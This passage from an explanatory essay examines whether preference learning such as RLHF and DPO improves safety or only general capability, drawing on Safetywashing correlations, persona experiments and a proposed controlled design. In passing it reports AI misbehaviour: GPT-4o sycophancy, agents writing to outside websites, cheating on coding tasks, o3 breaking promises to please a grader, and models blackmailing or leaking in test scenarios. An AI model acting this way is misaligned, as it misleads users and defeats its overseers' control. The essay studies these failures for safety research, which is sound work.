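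Companies can also report only the problems they notice. "Goblin" is an unusual word and easy to search for, yet the first investigation included it only because one researcher asked. A habit of leaving out warnings would be much harder to find, because there is no word to count. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to detect failures from users' responses. This could reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but it may work less well for flattery, which many users enjoy.

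A company also chooses what to publish and how to describe it. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy before the GPT-4o launch. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI admitted it had not disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. The admission came a day after independent researchers described the episode. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed six other incidents and published a policy of reporting such behaviour even before it has explained or fixed it, according to Pearl's *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (2026).

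### What another method might have done

Post-mortems rarely include a controlled comparison. The GPT-4o update combined several changes, and OpenAI says only that each "may have played a part". OpenAI didn't report results for the same update without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal.

Smaller experiments can supply some of the missing comparisons. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, to train small open models to mention goblins under one system prompt, then tested them under others. When the training prompt was taken from the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit was mostly confined to that prompt, with a rate of goblin mentions 62 percentage points higher than under the others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread to other prompts. A Llama model mentioned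 goblins in 60% of its responses under the training prompt and in 51% under others.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to how far the training prompt moves the model from its default character. In their account, training under a prompt close to the default changes something all contexts share, while training under an unusual persona mostly changes that persona. They measured each prompt's distance from the default inside the model before training. Across 15 training prompts and four habits, this distance had an average correlation with how narrowly the habit stayed confined to the training prompt of 0.72 for a Qwen model and 0.59 for a Llama model.

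Earlier training mattered too. The table shows how often models mentioned goblins after training with no system prompt, after training under another prompt, and after both in turn.

| Goblin training | Under the second stage's prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Another prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt, then another prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

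Training under a specific prompt hardly affected the model's behaviour in other contexts unless it had already learned the habit without a prompt. This fits the loop OpenAI describes. Once mentions of goblins had entered the general training data, further training on the Nerdy personality may have spread the habit to other contexts more easily. OpenAI's models are much larger and learned the habit through reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows only that this explanation is plausible.

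Zhao and colleagues also tested a way to contain the habit. They penalised the model for changing how it responds without a system prompt:

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss on the goblin examples} + D_{\text{KL}}(\text{original model} \,\|\, \text{trained model}),$$

where the second term compares the two models' responses when there is no system prompt. For the Llama model trained as a helpful assistant, this cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 51% to 6%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly, from 60% to 64%.

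In a reinforcement learning experiment on programming problems, a similar penalty reduced cheating from 50% to 0.2% under the training prompt itself. That is a good result for cheating, but it would be a drawback for a personality that users have chosen, because the penalty might remove the playful style along with the goblins.

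## Whether preference learning can be separated from general capability

The flattery and the goblins were matters of style, but people also prefer correct answers, working code and advice that fits their problem. A policy trained on their choices may therefore become more capable as well as more agreeable. This matters to researchers who study preference learning to make AI safer, because a more capable system can also do more harm.

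### The argument from side effects

Hendrycks and Mazeika compare two ways of raising a safety score. Suppose a model scores 60 on tests of both safety and general ability. One method raises safety to 70 and leaves ability at 60. Another raises both to 70, and the ten-point gain in ability is called the capabilities externality. The first method clearly makes the model safer, but the second may not, because extra ability helps a model avoid accidents but also makes it more dangerous if someone misuses it.

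Hendrycks and Mazeika expect preference learning to raise general capability as well, because users prefer smarter models. They therefore ask safety researchers to measure a method's effect on both its safety goal and standard tests of capability, such as image recognition. They count a method as improving safety if it improves the balance between the two, and they advise more cautious researchers to look for methods with almost no effect on capability.

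Hendrycks and co-authors propose modelling enduring values instead. They describe models that estimate how much pleasure, autonomy or knowledge an action would bring, and an "artificial conscience" that blocks morally suspect actions. A "moral parliament" would combine the verdicts of several ethical theories when those verdicts conflict. To limit gains in general capability, they would use what a model has already learned about the world instead of training it to predict consequences better. They say researchers can easily avoid such gains this way, but give no measurements.

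### Measuring capability with one number

Hendrycks later co-wrote *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which uses a three-step method to measure how closely results on safety tests follow general ability. The title is the paper's term for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

The analysis starts with a table of 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, which cover subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. It rescales each benchmark's scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that benchmarks with more spread-out scores don't dominate.

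The second step finds the table's *first principal component*, the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. A model's capability score is

$$\text{capability}_i = \sum_j w_j z_{ij},$$

where $z_{ij}$ is model $i$'s rescaled score on benchmark $j$ and $w_j$ is that benchmark's weight. This one number captures 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. It ranges from −7.56 for a small Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

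Finally, they rank the models by capability and by each safety measure, and calculate the rank correlation. Without ties, this is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)},$$

where $m$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the correlation is 0.8, or 80%. A higher score always means safer behaviour, so a negative correlation means that more capable models behave worse.

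| Benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | A language model's ratings of answers, designed to match human preferences | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two answers | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Restraint in text adventure games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
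| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Ren and colleagues conclude that benchmarks of human preference mostly measure capability.

The comparison with 67.5% slightly understates how much Chatbot Arena differs from capability benchmarks, because that figure compares single benchmarks with each other, whereas the table compares each measure with a less noisy combined score. If 12 benchmarks all have a correlation of 0.675 with each other, a thirteenth of the same kind would have a correlation of about 0.81 with their average. By that standard, MT-Bench looks like one more capability benchmark, but Chatbot Arena looks more distinct. The sample is also small. With 26 independent models, a measured correlation of 0.62 is compatible with a true one anywhere from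 about 0.3 to 0.8.

The ETHICS result is a problem for the proposal to model enduring values, since moral knowledge scores correlated more closely with capability than scores on either preference benchmark did. Ren and colleagues suggest that the important difference may be between knowing what is right and tending to do it, but they warn against relying on that distinction without measurements. For example, more capable models were more sycophantic. The correlation was almost the same (−65.6%) among base models, which have had no chat training, so preference training can't be the whole explanation.

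### Results for newer models

Votes still correlate with capability among the models of 2025 and 2026. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes on 116 models, taken from Compar:IA, a French government site that works like Chatbot Arena. For the 38 models in both rankings, the site's ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The correlation was 0.75 with GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, but only 0.42 with LiveBench, a mixed set of tasks.

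Correcting votes for formatting lowered their correlation with the index slightly, to 0.70, a change within the margin of error. Correcting for length and language as well lowered it to 0.64. One possible reason the correlation fell rather than rose is that more capable models also present their answers better, so correcting for style also removes some information about ability.

Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of capability benchmarks, and of 0.90 between the benchmarks and its index. The 0.90 is more comparable to the 0.72 for French votes, although it is somewhat inflated because the index includes those benchmarks. Votes therefore seem to follow general capability, but less closely than a typical capability benchmark does.

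All these correlations depend on which models are in the sample. Epoch AI notes that a wide range of release dates raises them, because a model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 on almost any test. Small samples can also mislead. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on several safety benchmarks. Two of the scores had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but +0.02 across 18 models.

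The choice of metric also greatly affected the correlation with general capability. One of their benchmarks tests whether a model can tell safe records of agent behaviour from unsafe ones. Accuracy averaged over both kinds of record had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while the share of safe records that models correctly recognised had a correlation of only 0.16.

In newer data, too, more capable models behaved worse on some measures. Wang and colleagues tested 21 models in fictional scenarios, and those with more knowledge were worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks (−0.44). In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that more capable models did worse on measures of privacy and unsafe behaviour. Their main findings held for models released before and after October 2024.

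*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that eight safety benchmarks measured three separate abilities across 134 models, so safety is not a single scale that can be compared with capability. Popularity with users is also a poor predictor of dangerous tendencies. In *PropensityBench* (2025), Chatbot Arena ratings correlated at only about 0.10 with safe behaviour.

### What a correlation across models leaves open

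A correlation between ability and user ratings across models doesn't show how preference training affects any one model. Suppose three base models score 40, 60 and 80 on ability and have user ratings of 1000, 1100 and 1200. Preference training then raises each rating by 50 points and lowers each ability score by 1. The rank correlation is 1.0 both before and after training, even though training made every model slightly less able.

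The same caution applies to the ETHICS benchmark. More capable models tend to score higher on it, which suggests that they know more about morality, but not that teaching a model about morality improves its general capability.

The correlation may also come from differences in developers' resources. A company that can afford a large training run can usually also afford more human feedback, so its models may do well on both measures for separate reasons. The base models allow a partial check because they have had no chat training. Their MT-Bench scores still had a 64.2% correlation with capability, so much of the link exists without that training.

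*Safetywashing* uses the *Brier score* as an example of how the same measure can behave differently across models and within one model. The score is the average squared difference between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence scores 0.09. One that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence scores 0.24, which is worse. Both models' stated confidence matches their accuracy exactly, so the difference in scores comes entirely from ability.

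Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. But if a developer changes only how one model states its confidence, any change in its Brier score reflects that alone. Ren and colleagues accept that the score may isolate this effect when researchers compare techniques on a single model. Scores on a preference benchmark could likewise correlate with capability across models and still reflect a change of tone within a single model.

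They reply that rules about holding the model constant don't last. In research on corrupted images, early measures of robustness accounted for general ability, but later work gradually stopped using them. If a larger model can raise a popular score, developers will be tempted to use one. That is a good reason to design benchmarks that are harder to misuse, but the effect of preference training still has to be measured by testing a model before and after that training.

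### Before and after preference training

The two best-known early comparisons had different results. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that their larger models improved on almost all language evaluations, while the smallest ones got worse. InstructGPT did worse on some public benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues reduced these losses by mixing in further training on ordinary text, but *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that some remained.

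In the RewardBench 2 experiments, reinforcement learning with well-matched reward models raised the Tulu policy's average score by about six points, while a reward model with reversed preferences lowered it. The training procedure was the same, so much of the difference must have come from the content of the preferences.

Recent studies of direct preference optimisation (DPO) mostly find small effects on general capability. In *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), ordinary DPO raised the average over six general benchmarks from 67.3% to 68.2% for Qwen3-8B and from 53.6% to 53.9% for Gemma4-E2B. The paper's own variant, which is meant to teach facts without changing style, raised Qwen3-8B's average by 0.2 points and lowered Gemma4-E2B's by 2.1. *LSC-DPO* (2026), which tests another variant, found no consistent loss compared with the model before preference training, though results differed between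 tasks and model families.

The amount of preference training also affects general ability. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) reports that every method tested could lower general ability by the end of five passes through the data. With *Olmo 3* (2025), scores rose and then fell as the developers added preference pairs, and different skills peaked at different points. Scores on a mathematics competition were still rising after those on a chat benchmark and a set of logic puzzles had begun to fall.

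Chat training can also make a model's stated confidence a worse guide to whether it is correct, which matters for safety. Ren and colleagues found that the error in stated confidence was 11.5% larger on average in chat models than in base models. Chat training includes both preference learning and imitation of example answers, so this comparison doesn't show which is responsible.

### New skill or existing skill

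A higher score after preference training may mean that the model has learned something new, or that it makes better use of what it had already learned. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, ran experiments that help distinguish these possibilities. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer was no better than the model's own answers. They also trained it to imitate the preferred answers.

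| Training | Average over eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| Imitate answers from weaker models | 56.1 |
| Prefer those answers to even worse ones | 64.5 |
| Imitate its own answers | 62.7 |
| Prefer its own answers to a smaller model's | 64.3 |
| Prefer the smaller model's answers to its own | 63.2 |

When the preferred answers were the model's own, they could not have contained facts or methods that were new to it. The small gain therefore fits the idea that preference training brings out existing skill, though the rejected answers may still have taught the model which mistakes to avoid. The largest single improvement, 1.8 points, was on a test of following precise instructions, while the score on one set of reasoning tasks fell by 1.3 points. These changes look more like a shift in how the model responds than a general rise in ability.

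In this experiment, Geng and colleagues assumed that the larger model's answer in each pair was better, and no person judged the pairs. Preference training can thus raise benchmark scores without human preferences, if the pairs differ in quality.

In one test of direct preference optimisation (DPO), every preferred response had three sections with bold headings and every rejected one had two. After training on these pairs, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model went from an average of 5.9 such sections to 81.1, turning almost every word into a heading. The average was 1.1 when the labels were reversed and 6.1 when both responses had three sections. DPO strengthened whatever distinguished the two responses, whether or not it was related to skill. The size of the capabilities externality should therefore depend heavily on how the responses in each pair differ.

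Repeated sampling offers another way to look for new skill. Suppose preference training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 20% of attempts to 50%. The original model already had a 97% chance of solving the problem at least once in 16 attempts. It would be much better evidence of new skill if the model had never solved the problem in hundreds of attempts before training, and then solved it regularly afterwards.

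Most users would hardly notice the difference, because the model has become more useful either way. The difference matters more for misuse, because someone willing to sample many answers and check them could already have obtained the first kind of solution from the original model.

### Whether preference learning is safety work

Critics of preference learning as a safety project also have arguments that don't depend on correlations. Ren and colleagues, who present both sides, include the argument that current practice serves "business alignment" because it fits models to tasks such as completing code and editing copy. Another argument is that people often choose things they later regret. The GPT-4o update gives some support to this second argument, because users liked responses that OpenAI later considered harmful.

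One argument in favour rests on the distinction between capability (what a system can do) and "aimability" (how readily people can direct it towards a goal). In a new situation, a system might keep its skills but use them to pursue the wrong goal. Ren and colleagues dismiss many such distinctions as making no practical difference, because scores on existing preference benchmarks correlate so closely with capability.

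That conclusion is too strong. A benchmark can't distinguish skill from having the right goal if it contains no cases where a skilled model pursues the wrong one. Other experiments do include such cases. A simulated arm learned to control its joints but only spun, and late-stage o3 broke promises when it predicted that the grader would reward doing so. Ren and colleagues themselves say that if dangerous edge cases persist as models improve, current alignment benchmarks fail to capture them.

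Defenders of the research also argue on practical grounds that more ambitious schemes for supervising AI, such as having two systems debate in front of a human judge, still need a model that learns from scarce human judgements. Without a working basic method, researchers could not test where it fails or whether the more ambitious schemes do better. Much of the evidence on over-optimisation, shortcuts and reward-seeking comes from systems trained with the basic method.

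A broader form of this argument holds that safety researchers must advance capabilities to study future risks. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected safety problems don't require this, and that safety researchers can wait for others to build more capable systems and then study those. The reply works well for finished methods that companies use anyway, but less well for a method that has yet to be built, since a company may build only the parts that sell.

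The dispute also depends on how soon companies would have trained on human feedback without safety researchers' work. Defenders argue that companies had strong commercial reasons to do so, and that safety researchers therefore brought the technique forward only slightly. If so, those researchers did little to speed up AI, but they can also take little credit for making chatbots more helpful and less offensive. The main benefit they could claim is letting others start studying the method's failures sooner.

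Critics reply that even a small head start can do harm if it sets off a race, and some blame RLHF for much of the investment that followed ChatGPT. Defenders attribute more of ChatGPT's success to the chat format and the ease of trying it, and think that training on good example conversations would have worked nearly as well. They add that holding back useful products might only delay the investment and leave less time to adapt to it. Benchmark scores can't settle this, because InstructGPT's success with labellers made RLHF commercially valuable even though the training lowered some scores.

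The alternative also faces objections. Hendrycks and co-authors list the view that models should learn what people actually do rather than follow abstract moral theories, and the worry that talk of ethics will put off technical researchers. Neither objection shows that learning task preferences makes AI safer. A more useful test is whether a given project addresses a failure that developers would otherwise leave unfixed. Making summaries more pleasant to read would fail that test, since customers already pay for it. Detecting a policy that follows its grader against its users' wishes is more likely to pass.

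### An experiment that could separate the two

A developer could separate preference learning from gains in capability by training several copies of one base model with the same prompts, the same amount of compute and responses of similar length. The copies' training would differ only in the contrast between the responses in each pair.

| Copy | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
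| Taste | Correct, and chosen by people | Equally correct, but not chosen |
| Correctness | Correct | Wrong, in the same style |
| Ordinary | Chosen by people | Not chosen, whether correct or wrong |
| Shuffled | Either response from a taste pair, at random | The other response |

The taste copy is the most important one because both of its responses are correct, so it can't improve simply by learning to prefer right answers. The shuffled copy shows the effect of the extra training when the labels carry no information.

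The developer would then report two results for every copy. The first is how often new people prefer its responses to the base model's when both are correct. The second is its change on capability benchmarks, with the effect of the extra training removed:

$$\text{externality} = \Delta\text{capability}_{\text{copy}} - \Delta\text{capability}_{\text{shuffled}}.$$

Suppose capability changes by +0.1 points for the taste copy, +2.0 for the ordinary copy and −0.5 for the shuffled one. Subtracting the shuffled copy's change gives an externality of 0.6 points for taste and 2.5 for ordinary preferences, so matching the pairs for correctness removes about three quarters of the externality. If people also like the taste copy's responses nearly as much as the ordinary copy's, developers could teach most of the preference with little of the side effect. Repeated sampling would help show whether the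 remaining gain came from new skill. To call the result a gain in safety, developers would also need to measure a safety goal, such as less sycophancy.

Some existing studies use parts of this design. Geng and colleagues reversed the labels and kept the starting model fixed. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares five preference datasets, one of them devoted to code, on the same two starting models. In OpenAI's experiment on beneficial traits, the comparison model received an equal amount of ordinary training. Reporting capability and safety side by side is also becoming more common. The dashboard described in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* does this, but it compares finished models, so it can't isolate the effect of one stage of training.

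Matching pairs of responses for correctness is easiest in mathematics and programming, where a program can check both. Essays and personal advice often have no agreed right answer, and if one response contained a hidden error, the labels would reflect capability as well as preference. Even two correct solutions can differ in ways that affect ability. If people prefer solutions that show every step, a model trained on that preference may begin to work through problems more carefully and get more of them right. Matching for correctness would not remove this side effect.
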